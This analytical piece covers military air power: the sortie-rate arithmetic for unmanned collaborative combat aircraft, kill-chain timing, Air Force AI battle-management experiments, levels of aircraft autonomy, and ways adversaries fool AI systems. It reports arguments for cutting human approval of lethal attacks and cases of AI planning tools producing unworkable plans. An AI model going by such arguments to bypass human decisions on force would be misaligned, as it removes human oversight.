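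| 10 fighters flying three times a day, 10 CCA flying once | 40 | $1.2 billion |
| 10 fighters flying three times a day, 10 MMA flying once | 40 | $1.0 billion |

On these figures, four extra fighters flown to their limit would provide slightly more sorties than the CCA would by flying once a day, for nearly the same money. The case for CCA therefore depends on other advantages. They might fly more than once a day, and they need no pilot aboard, which matters because few air forces have enough pilots to fly every fighter three times a day for weeks. Officials also told the Congressional Research Service that operators could train mostly in simulators, so the aircraft would fly less in peacetime and might need less maintenance. MMA save more money, but they are meant to succeed the Reaper and can't do all of a fighter's work.

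### What the formula leaves out

Teakle's formula has no term for the enemy. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model that has one, and in it numbers matter more than speed. Each side's losses depend on how many opponents are shooting at it and how fast each one shoots. A larger force both inflicts more damage and has more aircraft to absorb the damage it receives, so its strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in direct proportion to its rate of fire.

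If ten aircraft fight twenty but shoot twice as fast, the ten have a strength of 2 × 10², or 200, and the twenty have a strength of 20², or 400. The twenty win with about 14 left, and the ten would have to shoot four times as fast to be equal. Real air battles seldom fit the model well, because the aircraft rarely all fight at once and surprise decides many encounters. Still, the model gives some reason to suspect that a small, quick force needs more speed than the momentum formula implies.

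Losses also build up faster in a small force that flies often. If defences shoot down one aircraft in every 50 sorties and nobody replaces them, ten aircraft flying three times a day will be down to five or six after ten days, and will fly about 16 sorties a day. Twenty aircraft flying twice a day will be down to about 13, and will fly about 27. The smaller force's daily sorties will have fallen from three-quarters of the larger force's to about three-fifths.

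Commanders can send cheap unmanned aircraft where they would not risk a crew, which is a better argument for these aircraft than the number of sorties they can fly. The Mitchell Institute uses the Air Force's word "attritable" for aircraft cheap enough to use this way. But an air force must still replace what it loses, and a factory that builds 150 aircraft a year turns out about three a week. If a war destroyed one Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) a day, the fleet would shrink even with the factory working at full capacity.

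The Mitchell Institute expected missile attacks on airbases, rather than air combat, to destroy the most American aircraft in a war with China or Russia. High sortie rates increase this risk because they require fuel, weapons and mechanics to be close together, which creates a good target. The US Air Force wants to spread its aircraft over many small sites instead, but preparing them for the next flight will probably take longer there. Some unmanned aircraft do not need a runway. The XQ-58A Valkyrie takes off from a launcher with a rocket's help and comes down by parachute, but such designs carry only modest loads.

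Plans to support a large unmanned fleet are much less advanced than plans to buy it. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress ask how the Air Force would store and transport hundreds of large unmanned aircraft. Harper (2026), in *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones*, reported in October that officials were in the early stages of planning how to maintain them. The F-35 shows the risk of neglecting support. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says the American military operates more than 800 of them. It also found that only a quarter were fully mission capable in fiscal 2025, Military Times reports. Many of the rest could still fly some missions, but multiplying 800 aircraft by their daily sorties would badly overstate the fleet's mass.

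A smaller force that matches a larger one by flying more often uses just as many weapons. Forty sorties a day with two weapons each use 80 weapons a day, whether 20 aircraft fly them or ten. The Air Force's plan for cheap cruise missiles averages about 5,600 a year, and a year's supply would last 70 days at that rate.

Sorties are also only a means to an end. In *Beyond Air Superiority* (2024), Michael Kreuzer, a US Air Force intelligence officer, distinguishes an air force's strength, which analysts measure in aircraft and sorties, from its power, which is its ability to make an opponent do what it wants. He argues that more strength can be counterproductive, for instance against an insurgent group that wants its enemy to escalate and kill civilians. Teakle's insistence on direction partly answers this, since a commander with a clear purpose should not order attacks that help the insurgents.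 The formula still treats all sorties as equal. If better weapons let one sortie achieve as much as two, ten aircraft can match twenty without operating any faster. A CCA that jams a radar may drop no bombs but allow four fighters to reach their targets.

### Small aircraft at low altitude

Kreuzer also thinks that cheap unmanned aircraft have undermined the classic model of air power, in which command of the air comes first, as it did for Douhet. US Air Force doctrine still describes control of the air as a precondition for control of the surface. But small unmanned aircraft can operate below the fight for that control, in what Kreuzer and others call the air littoral, the layer of airspace just above the ground where armies as well as air forces fly and shoot.

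In January 2024, attackers used an unmanned aircraft to kill three American service members at a base in Jordan without first winning control of the air. By Kreuzer's count, this was the first enemy airstrike to kill US troops on the ground in nearly 70 years, excluding missiles and attacks like those of 11 September 2001.

Kreuzer argues that small unmanned aircraft in Ukraine have contested Russia's formidable air defences by making them too expensive to use. If an interceptor missile costs $1 million and its target costs $10,000, the defender spends a hundred times as much as the attacker even when every shot hits. Many of these aircraft lack the height, speed and reach of conventional air power, so their users depend on numbers instead. Teakle's trade is the reverse, using speed to make up for a smaller force.

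Kreuzer accepts limits to this argument. He thinks a conventional offensive probably still needs air superiority, and that some lessons from Ukraine may not apply to a war among islands in the Pacific, where many small aircraft could not reach their targets. Defenders can also remove much of the cost advantage with guns, jammers and cheap interceptors, which both sides in Ukraine have used.

How much this matters depends on the force's goal. A defender may accept airspace that neither side can use freely, because that can be enough to stop an invasion. Collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) mainly serve the older contest for air superiority, which the US Air Force wants them to help its fighters win. They could add many aircraft to that fight, but at $30 million each, they are an expensive way to counter thousands of small aircraft flying below them.

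## Where does the time go in an air attack, and how much can autonomy save?

Air forces attack most targets from a plan that takes about three days to prepare. When a target appears after the plan is finished, they attack it within minutes or hours. Software can speed up parts of both processes. But the parts it speeds up most are often not the ones that take longest, so the whole attack may become only slightly quicker.

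### The three-day plan

The main plan is the air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions across a theatre, normally for a 24-hour period. Staff usually need 72 to 96 hours to develop one, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. They start with what the commander wants the attacks to achieve. Software can gather the results of earlier attacks to help with this step, but a person has to set the aims.

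Intelligence staff then choose and study possible targets. They work out how each one fits into a larger system (such as a power grid), ask other agencies to check the intelligence, and confirm that an attack would comply with the law of war. The joint commander, who directs all the services in the campaign, approves a ranked list. Sites that nobody may attack go on a separate no-strike list. Software can search images and compare databases much faster than people. It can also flag a target close to a hospital, but an officer still has to decide whether the attack is lawful and worth the risk.

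The next stage, which planners call weaponeering, is mostly calculation. Staff work out which weapons would have the desired effect, how likely they are to succeed, and which available aircraft could carry them. They then write an order that keeps the aircraft out of one another's way and send it to the flying units. Computers are well suited to this work and could probably cut hours of it to minutes.

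After that, much of the work is physical. The U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) notes that ground crews need time to prepare aircraft, and aircrews need time to plan their missions and may have to fly from distant airfields. An unmanned aircraft that works out its own route saves some planning time, but mechanics must still fuel and arm it. After the attack, staff assess the results, often over many days, because information arrives late and from several sources.

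Commanders have some choice over the length of the cycle, which can vary between theatres. The 2016 text gave a range of 44 to 96 hours. But a shorter cycle would not by itself produce more attacks, because staff work on about five orders at once. On a given day they may be assessing yesterday's order, carrying out today's, writing tomorrow's, choosing targets for the day after and setting aims for the day after that. Each order takes several days, but a new one comes out every day. The number of attacks in each order depends on how many aircraft, crews and weapons are available.

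Faster planning would mainly let staff use fresher information. Suppose an enemy moves each of its missile launchers every 48 hours, at different times. If the planners' information is 72 hours old when the aircraft arrive, every launcher will have moved. If it is 36 hours old, about a quarter will still be where the planners expected. The other three-quarters of the attacks would still hit empty ground, so the force needs another way to deal with targets that move.

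Delegation does not necessarily shorten the cycle either. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) describes a wing that flew from Incirlik in Turkey during the 1991 war against Iraq. Its commander, Brigadier General Lee Downer, received three broad tasks in northern Iraq and largely decided for himself how to carry them out. The wing wrote its own air tasking order and flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day, but it still planned its attacks four to seven days ahead.

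For targets in the order, approval adds no delay at the moment of attack, because the crews already have engagement authority, the right to permit the use of a weapon. The air commander passes it to them once the joint commander has approved the missions. Planners can also keep a mission on call for a building that would become a target only if a particular person or piece of equipment arrived there, and schedule the mission if the intelligence comes in time.

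### The minutes after a target appears

Some targets appear too late for the day's planned list. The US Air Force calls attacks outside that list dynamic targeting. According to its 2016 text, aircraft can strike such targets within minutes of the information becoming available, contrary to a common belief that a request must reach the headquarters three or four days in advance. The staff follow six steps, known together as the kill chain.

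| Step | What people do | What software can do | What physics fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Choose where to look | Pick out likely targets from images and signals | The position of the sensors, and cloud or terrain in the way |
| Fix | Decide what the object is | Compare reports and calculate a location | How much detail a sensor can see at that distance |
| Track | Decide whether it is worth following | Follow it and predict its route | Line of sight and the aircraft's fuel |
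| Target | Choose a weapon, weigh the risk to civilians, approve the attack | Rank the available weapons and estimate the damage | Which aircraft are in range and what they carry |
| Engage | Order or carry out the attack | Steer the aircraft and the weapon | Flight time |
| Assess | Decide whether to attack again | Compare images from before and after | Smoke, dust and the time an effect takes to show |

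A single unmanned aircraft already circling overhead can find a vehicle, follow it and attack it without handing the target over to another aircraft. But if the attack needs approval from a headquarters, the request still has to go to someone who may be thousands of kilometres away and busy with other things.

Flight time is the hardest part to shorten after the target has appeared. A jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes eight minutes to cover 120 kilometres, and an unmanned aircraft flying at 300 kilometres an hour takes 24. Better onboard software can do little to reduce these times. Commanders can shorten the flight by keeping aircraft near places where they expect targets, but they need enough aircraft to keep some waiting there.

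### What a faster step saves

Suppose an attack takes 30 minutes from the first report to the weapon's arrival. Staff spend 10 minutes identifying the target, 4 matching a weapon to it and 8 getting approval, and the aircraft then flies for 8 minutes. These figures are invented. The table compares several ways to shorten the process.

| Arrangement | Identify | Match | Approve | Fly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
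| No changes | 10 min | 4 min | 8 min | 8 min | 30 min |
| Software matches the weapon | 10 min | 10 sec | 8 min | 8 min | 26 min 10 sec |
| Software matches the weapon, nobody approves | 10 min | 10 sec | None | 8 min | 18 min 10 sec |
| Software matches the weapon, aircraft flies while staff seek approval | 10 min | 10 sec | 8 min | During approval | 18 min 10 sec |
| Software matches the weapon, identification takes half as long, aircraft waits nearby | 5 min | 10 sec | 8 min | 2 min | 15 min 10 sec |

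The software makes the matching step 24 times faster, but the attack arrives less than four minutes sooner. Computer engineers know this problem from Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who described in 1967 why adding processors to a computer brings limited gains. If a step takes up a fraction *p* of the total time, and someone makes that step *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by this factor:

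speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is 4/30 and *s* is 24, so the whole chain becomes about 1.15 times faster. Even if matching took no time, the other steps would still take 26 minutes. The slowest remaining step, which is identification in this example, therefore matters most. Halving it would save five minutes, while eliminating matching would save only four.

Removing approval saves another eight minutes, which is a strong argument for doing so if no other step can change. But the force saves the same eight minutes if the aircraft sets off while a person is still deciding. Some of those flights will be wasted because the person will sometimes refuse, and the aircraft may be unavailable for another task in the meantime. The last arrangement in the table is the quickest, and it also keeps the full eight minutes for approval. A force should therefore look for time savings in the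 rest of the chain before it gives up the human decision.

By contrast, First Lieutenant Ian Palmer, a US Air Force electronic warfare officer, argues in *Accelerating Decision-Making Through Human-Machine Teaming* that as long as people make the decisions, their thinking time will limit how fast an operation can go. Faster tools help only to a point, so he wants the air force to reduce the human role "whenever possible". His essay won a 2024 doctrine contest run by the LeMay Center.

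The argument is strongest in air defence, which is Palmer's example. Before a defender may shoot down an unmanned aircraft, one authority must identify it as hostile, another must commit a fighter or missile battery against it, and a third must permit the engagement. This process works against a single intruder, but Palmer worries about an enemy who sends many at once to different places, so that the same few people have to follow them all.

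Requests can then arrive faster than one officer can handle them. An officer who spends eight minutes on each request can handle seven or eight an hour. If 20 arrive in an hour, about 12 are still waiting at the end, and the next will wait more than an hour and a half. Faster identification makes the queue longer because requests reach the officer sooner. Three officers could keep up with 20 requests an hour, but an enemy with cheap aircraft can send 40. Existing doctrine allows regional and sector commanders to share the work, but Palmer objects that they have no way to delegate their authority further down when they too are overloaded.

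He proposes letting commanders choose how closely people supervise the machine and change that choice during an operation. Against a swarm, a commander might let the system engage unless a person vetoes it. Under restrictive rules or against an especially sensitive target, a person would approve every attack. This is a reasonable answer to the queue in air defence, where people must act before an incoming aircraft arrives and delay may lead to deaths. It is less persuasive for a planned raid on a bridge, because the target will still be there after an eight-minute delay.

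### When approval was the delay, and when headquarters helped

Mullah Omar's escape in October 2001 shows that approval can take far longer than the other steps in an air attack. A Predator, an early unmanned aircraft, was already watching his convoy, so autonomy could have saved little time on identification or flight. Nearly all the delay came from waiting for a decision from Florida, and faster software would not have shortened that wait.

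On 12 March 1994, French soldiers serving with the United Nations near the Bosnian town of Bihac came under heavy artillery fire from Bosnian Serb forces and asked for air support. Two A-10 attack aircraft arrived within minutes, and an AC-130 gunship joined them later. NATO had already authorised such attacks, but only at the request of the UN Secretary-General's special representative. The representative took several hours to decide, while trying to reach a political solution with the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadzic. Many French soldiers were injured in the meantime.

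Approval came at midnight. By then the weather had become a problem, communications were poor and the crews were struggling to find the targets again, so NATO cancelled the mission. A long wait can therefore lead to further delay or cancellation. If the target moves during the eight minutes of approval in the worked example, staff may have to spend another ten minutes identifying it, and by then the approval may no longer apply.

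The U.S. Air Force uses Bihac as a warning against commanders who hold on to authority for too long. The case supports that warning, but the representative also had a political decision to make. An air attack might have changed the UN's relations with one of the warring sides across the whole country, and the pilots overhead could not judge that risk. A better arrangement might have specified in advance when troops under fire could get air support without a new political decision. Air Force doctrine also allows commanders to keep authority to reduce strategic risk, or when subordinates lack the information to decide.

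Central direction helped in Libya on 20 October 2011, when about 75 vehicles tried to break out of Sirte. NATO reported that an attack on one vehicle scattered the convoy, and about 20 of the others then continued south. A second aircraft attacked that group and destroyed or damaged about ten vehicles. An American Predator and a French jet took part, and France's defence minister said NATO's command had alerted the French crew to the column. Muammar Qaddafi, the country's deposed leader, was in the convoy. Rebel fighters captured him after the attack, and he died the same day.

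A headquarters that could see reports from several countries' aircraft was well placed to send a second aircraft after the vehicles that got away. Two crews with separate chains of command might not have arranged this so quickly by themselves. NATO also said it had not known Qaddafi was there. It treated the armed vehicles as a threat to civilians, so nobody had to ask for special permission to attack a head of state. In the Omar case, by contrast, Omar's importance seems to have pushed the decision up the chain of command.

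Distant staff had also done much of the target work earlier in the Libyan war. Major General Margaret Woodward, who commanded the American air forces in its opening phase, said that a targeting centre developed about 75 per cent of her targets and 90 per cent of the weapon solutions. She praised the speed and accuracy of its assessments. Waiting for a decision from someone far away causes delay, but distant specialists can save time by doing work that a small local staff could not.

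### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas to test how much time software can save. The series is called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software developers watch air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, then write tools for one part of the job and revise them as the battle managers comment. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the service divides command and control into 52 decisions, and that each of the 2025 experiments covered one of them.

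| Experiment | Task | People without software | Results with software | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what actions are possible against a target | Time not published | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid answers | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Errors on par with people's overall, but some plans unworkable |
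| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build full plans of action | About 19 minutes, 48 per cent viable | Under a minute | Best tool 97 per cent viable |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking | Five or six taskings in the same time | No error rate published |

In DASH 1, four companies and a military software team worked with American and Canadian battle managers. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the battle managers first went through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. This is a fairer test than timing the software alone, because it includes the people who have to use it. But the participants had more practice by the time they used the new software, which may account for some of the improvement.

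The DASH 2 results are harder to interpret. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* says that software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people did. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Yet going from 16 minutes to 8 seconds is a 120-fold improvement. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a factor of 400 from the time per plan. These figures cannot all describe the same measurement, so none is a safe basis for predicting how much sooner a real attack would happen.

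Two of the tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to read those for a single problem. The tools ranked their solutions, so in practice a person would look only at the top few. The tools' value then depends on how good the ranking is.

Some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the programme, told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that the software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Such an error is easy to miss because the weapon may suit the target on a clear day. About 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, though officials said that a single correction would have raised this above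 90 per cent. Claude expected that people would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future".

The eight-second figure leaves out the time this checking takes. If an officer in the worked example spends two minutes checking the software's choice of weapon, the attack takes about 28 minutes instead of 26, which halves the time saved. The officer may also need to know enough to choose the weapon unaided.

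The most striking result came from DASH 3, in which operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan airstrikes, move aircraft away from a damaged base and protect a drifting warship, among other problems. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of those made by people. The organisers saw no hallucinations (false information made up by an AI system). The organisers could not simulate the weather fully, so staff introduced its effects by hand.

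Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately set problems outside the operators' normal training, and one participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of material beforehand, including tables of weapon performance, which people forgot under pressure but the software retained. The company with the best tool had also converted all the spreadsheets and text into a form its program could use. In a real war, someone would have to keep doing that as the information changed.

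The 97 per cent is also the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent is people's typical performance. The gap would probably be smaller between the best tool and the best crew working on familiar problems with their own equipment. Still, people also have to solve unfamiliar problems in war, and the software's advantage there could be very useful. Developers had only two weeks to write these tools, and AI has improved a great deal since 2025, so the error rates are probably a poor guide to what a well-funded system could do now.

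Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. He also noted that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. Amdahl's law applies to those steps too. If all 13 took equally long, making one of them instantaneous would reduce the total time by less than 8 per cent.

In May 2026 the air force combined three of the steps in a larger experiment called MASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* explains that one tool proposed actions against a target, another matched weapons to those actions, and a third added the supporting aircraft and other help each attack would need. Different companies supplied the tools, and government software passed data between them. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and could now complete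 five or six in that time.

This is one participant's estimate, and his team had practiced for a week. But it is closer to what a commander needs to know than the time a program takes to produce a list. If the team now finishes a tasking in about ten minutes, it is five or six times faster overall, far less than the 120-fold gain that the DASH 2 times imply for one task. Amdahl's law would predict this if the software had become very fast and human work took up most of the remaining ten minutes.

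Even those ten minutes do not include the whole chain. Ohlund pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to order an attack by space or cyber forces, and compared the job to that of a staff officer who prepares options for a general. A better list of options may help the general decide, but the decision still has to wait until the general is free.

When DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported on the MASH experiment, the air force was still analysing the data, and Ohlund described only early trends towards faster decisions. The air force ran another DASH in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew and rules of engagement that changed during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no times or error rates for that experiment. Ohlund said that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous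 problems with no perfect answer, where operators have to weigh one risk against another. Those problems will be more realistic but harder to score, since experts may disagree about which plan was better.

### Evidence from combat

In Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 air campaign against Iran, American special operations airmen used machine learning tools that were already available. Their commander, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, said that one tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). A commander's judgement from a real war carries some weight, but this one concerns the survival of aircraft, so it is not evidence that the force found targets sooner or identified them more accurately.

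A campaign's daily total of targets would not answer that question either. The coalition's plan to attack about 150 targets on the first day of the 1991 war reflected five months of preparation and a large fleet. An observer could have learned little from that total about how quickly the staff could deal with a new target. If an air force opens a war today with several times as many attacks, the reason may be better software, or more missiles and a longer target list.

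The time saved could be measured by comparing how long it takes to get from the first report of an unplanned target to the attack on it, for similar targets with and without the software. Accuracy would have to be measured separately, because a bomb can land within a metre of its aim point and still hit a school that was wrongly identified as a military target, and faster planning will not reveal that mistake. Investigators would have to establish afterwards what each target really was, which can take months, and in that time the software may have helped to choose thousands more.

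## How much do today's unmanned combat aircraft decide for themselves?

Today's unmanned combat aircraft can do most of their own flying and navigation, and the newest can hold formation and carry out tactics together. People still make most decisions about what to attack. In Ukraine, some small aircraft finish an attack alone after jamming cuts their radio link, but usually against a target a person has already picked.

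### Autonomy by function

An aircraft can be autonomous at one job and not at another, so a single label for the whole aircraft is misleading. In *Beyond Pixie Dust*, a Mitchell Institute paper, Penney, Olsen and Deptula (2022) proposed rating each job separately. They complained that people in the Air Force treated autonomy as pixie dust to sprinkle on hard problems.

The framework has three categories. "Core" is the flying that any aircraft has to do, which consists of aviating (controlling the aircraft) and navigating (working out where it should go). "Mission" covers sensors, tactics and weapons, and "teaming" covers work with other aircraft. Each category has five levels, of which the lowest three are degrees of automation and the top two are degrees of autonomy.

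Most of the decision-making passes from the person to the machine between levels 3 and 4. Suppose an unmanned aircraft is trying to get behind an enemy by flying off to one side and turning in as the enemy passes. At level 3 it follows a script. If the enemy turns towards it early, the script doesn't cover the resulting angle, so the aircraft flies straight on and gives the enemy a chance to attack. At level 4 it could start its turn sooner, climb to gain room or switch to a different tactic.

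Like other autonomous systems, a level 4 aircraft is less predictable, and it may respond differently if it meets the same situation twice. Even one that runs entirely on fixed rules may be hard to predict because so many of the rules interact.

Level 5 aircraft can also handle surprises, such as an engine failure or a threat they can't identify, but a person may still be involved. Penney and colleagues describe one that reports the problem to the pilot leading the formation and proposes a solution for approval.

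In one example, an aircraft rates 4 for both aviating and navigating, 2 for mission and 1 for teaming. It could find its own way round a storm, but a person would have to do much of the searching for targets and tell it where to fly in the formation.

The mission category is too broad to show who decides on an attack, because it includes both pointing a camera and releasing a missile. The table splits the category in two, using examples from the framework.

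| Job | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | A computer turns a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces | The aircraft manoeuvres freely within its performance limits |
| Navigating | A person plans a route and loads it | The aircraft plots a route and changes it for weather or threats |
| Coordinating | The aircraft keeps the place in formation that its leader assigned | The aircraft chooses its next task from what its teammates are doing |
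| Finding targets | A person searches the camera picture | The aircraft scans, identifies and tracks possible targets |
| Releasing weapons | The aircraft fires when a person tells it to | The aircraft takes its own shots |

Penney and colleagues call an aircraft that holds formation and fires on command a "missile truck". A "smart wingman" manages its own sensors, takes its own shots and may suggest moves to its leader.

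These levels describe what an aircraft can do, but a commander may allow it to do less. Releasing a weapon is technically one of the easiest jobs to automate, since a timer could do it. Confirming that the aircraft has the right target is much harder, so an aircraft that is poor at finding targets should not release weapons on its own, however well it flies.

### The "Nightfall" debate

About ten years before CCA first flew, American officers debated in the US Air Force's *Air and Space Power Journal* whether air combat would need machines that decide on their own.

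Blair and Helms (2013), two officers who had flown the Predator, thought that people would stay in charge. In *The Swarm, the Cloud, and the Importance of Getting There First*, they imagined a bomber crossing into enemy territory escorted by seven small unmanned combat aircraft. Air battle managers hand control of the escorts to an officer aboard the bomber, who uses them to help locate a missile site. In this scenario, machines extend human judgement over a larger area. Blair and Helms thought the main obstacle was cultural, because many in the Air Force did not accept the crews of remotely piloted aircraft as proper aviators.

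Byrnes (2014), in *Nightfall*, objected that others had not considered what an enemy would do. He argued that crewed fighters would lose to an enemy that let its machines fight without waiting for people. He based this on Boyd's OODA loop. A person takes 200 to 300 milliseconds to react to something simple, and a computer can make a huge number of corrections in that time. His imaginary aircraft, the FQ-X, would evade missiles, close to gun range, outmanoeuvre the crewed fighter and hit a chosen spot such as the engine. A human pilot, he wrote, "could never logically win" against it. Two cannon rounds would cost about $20, compared with $300,000 for a missile.

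His best evidence was a 2008 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a program learned by trial and error to manoeuvre a small aircraft into a firing position behind another. The flight path he reproduced covers only a few metres inside a laboratory.

Reaction time matters more in a gunfight than in a long-range missile fight. Two jets closing at 600 metres a second get 150 metres nearer in a quarter of a second, which can decide a gunfight. But a missile fired from 60 kilometres away takes a minute to arrive if it averages 1,000 metres a second. At that range, a quarter of a second matters much less than which side detected and identified the other first. Blair and Helms made a similar point when they described modern pilots as winning by using sensors and networks well. A computer may be better at that too, but not simply because it reacts faster.

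Byrnes also kept a larger role for people than his argument might suggest. He proposed dividing an engagement into searching, stalking, closure, capture and kill, and giving the aircraft a different degree of autonomy in each phase. The aircraft could turn off its data link to avoid detection while stalking and contact its operator when a moral question arose. Another option was to let it fire freely at unmanned aircraft but require consent before it killed anyone.

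Both ideas have practical problems. An operator can approve a shot only if the link works at that moment, which is when the enemy has most reason to jam it. The second idea also requires the aircraft to tell from a distance whether its target has a pilot aboard. Still, the two sides were closer than they seemed, and mainly disagreed about whether people would keep leading the fight from inside it.

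In 2015, Air & Space Power Journal printed a sequel by Byrnes and a reply from Kreuzer, the intelligence officer who later wrote about the air littoral. In *Examining Future Of Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles And Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, Kreuzer pointed out that since the 1940s experts had been predicting true AI within a generation. He regarded the program Byrnes cited as a set of calculations for particular scenarios. In the unmanned aircraft of the time, automation mostly handled routine flight and kept the aircraft under control if it lost its link.

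Kreuzer's technical doubts are much less convincing now that AI systems solve many problems nobody programmed them to solve. His political argument is still plausible. He expected governments to insist that an officer remain answerable for each use of force, even if a machine became better than people at identifying targets. But he also saw how autonomy might spread. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, seemed willing to accept automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. Kreuzer argued that, by the same logic, it should accept a network of unmanned aircraft defending friendly airspace.

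### AlphaDogfight and the X-62A

In August 2020, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a contest called the AlphaDogfight Trials. A program from Heron Systems, a small American company, fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator and won all five rounds. The result seemed to support Byrnes, and in 2021 Hunt, in *Welcome to the future of air combat*, asked whether it meant the era of human pilots was over.

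By 2025 Byrnes himself was more doubtful. That summer he and three other US Air Force officers published a critical article, *Ready, Fire, Aim* (Browne, Harp and colleagues). They pointed out that the winning program had perfect information about its opponent's position, speed and direction, while the human pilot did not. The contest therefore tested how well software could fly and manoeuvre, but not how well it could find the enemy.

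DARPA then moved the work to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly with a safety pilot aboard. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in it during a mock dogfight and said that the AI had "roughly an even fight" with an experienced pilot. The Air Force said that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the flight.

That was untrue. According to Browne and colleagues, the AI ran only during limited parts of the test flights. It could not take off, fly to the test area, set up the fight, end it safely, return to base or land. The opposing aircraft also sent it a continuous feed of accurate data. The Air Force corrected its press release after Browne and colleagues asked about it. Flying a real jet close to another was still an advance on a simulator, because the software has to cope with wind, imperfect measurements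 and the risk of a collision, though it was an advance in the job that software already did best.

Browne and colleagues give three reasons why the other jobs are harder:

- **Perception.** A pilot's displays may show friends as enemies, or aircraft where there are none. Pilots learn to recognise when they don't understand the situation, and to look for more information.
- **Data.** The most recent cases they cite of American pilots shooting down crewed aircraft are from 1999 and 2017, so there are few real examples for software to learn from. Simulations contain only what their designers know about the enemy.
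- **Deception.** Opponents using a strategy designed to exploit its weaknesses beat KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, in more than 97 per cent of games. US Marines got past a DARPA surveillance system by hiding in a cardboard box.

The article describes these barriers as close to insurmountable, which goes too far. It relies heavily on a comparison with self-driving cars and claims that companies such as Waymo had not yet successfully deployed fully autonomous vehicles. Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities when the article was published, and AI has improved considerably since.

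The comparison does support a narrower version of their argument. Waymo can collect data every day on the streets where its cars will drive, and other road users rarely try to fool them. An air force can't practise in an enemy's airspace before a war, and the enemy will constantly try to fool its aircraft. A convincing test would therefore require the unmanned aircraft to use its own sensors to find an opponent that is hiding.

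### What a pilot tells a CCA to do

The US Air Force became more cautious about autonomy as CCA got closer to production. In early 2023 its leaders wanted the aircraft to be able to operate "untethered", without constant contact with a person. Browne and colleagues report that by late 2024 Kendall wanted them within line-of-sight communication and "under tight control". If a CCA lost contact, it would return to base by default.

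The first tests of control from a cockpit used an older unmanned jet, General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger. An F-22 pilot directed one with a tablet over Nevada on 21 October 2025, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* explains that the tablet worked through a computing module that makes it easier to add new software to the F-22.

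In a further test at Edwards Air Force Base in California, the tasks included flying to waypoints, a combat air patrol and a sequence for engaging an airborne threat, Army Recognition reports. The pilot chooses the task in each case, but the amount of work left to the software varies. With a waypoint, the software only has to get the aircraft to a given position. For a patrol, a pilot can name an area and leave the software to work out the turns, speeds and timing. To engage a threat, the software has to keep recalculating an intercept as the target moves.

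The CCA themselves began with operators on the ground. In February, Military Times (2026) reported that General Atomics' YFQ-42A, the test version of the FQ-42, carried out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours on its first semi-autonomous mission. In April, an experimental U.S. Air Force unit led an exercise at Edwards with Anduril's YFQ-44A so that the aircraft's future users could start developing tactics.

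Crewed fighters flew alongside both types that summer but did not control them. Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, reported in September that teaming trials had not yet begun. Photographs of a CCA beside an F-35 are therefore poor evidence that the two were working together.

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in flight. The pilot gave "high-level tactical directives", and the aircraft's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to D'Urso's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026). The Air Force compared the pilot to a quarterback, who calls the plays in American football. F-22s will be the first fighters to direct collaborative combat aircraft from the air (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The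 Cockpit*).

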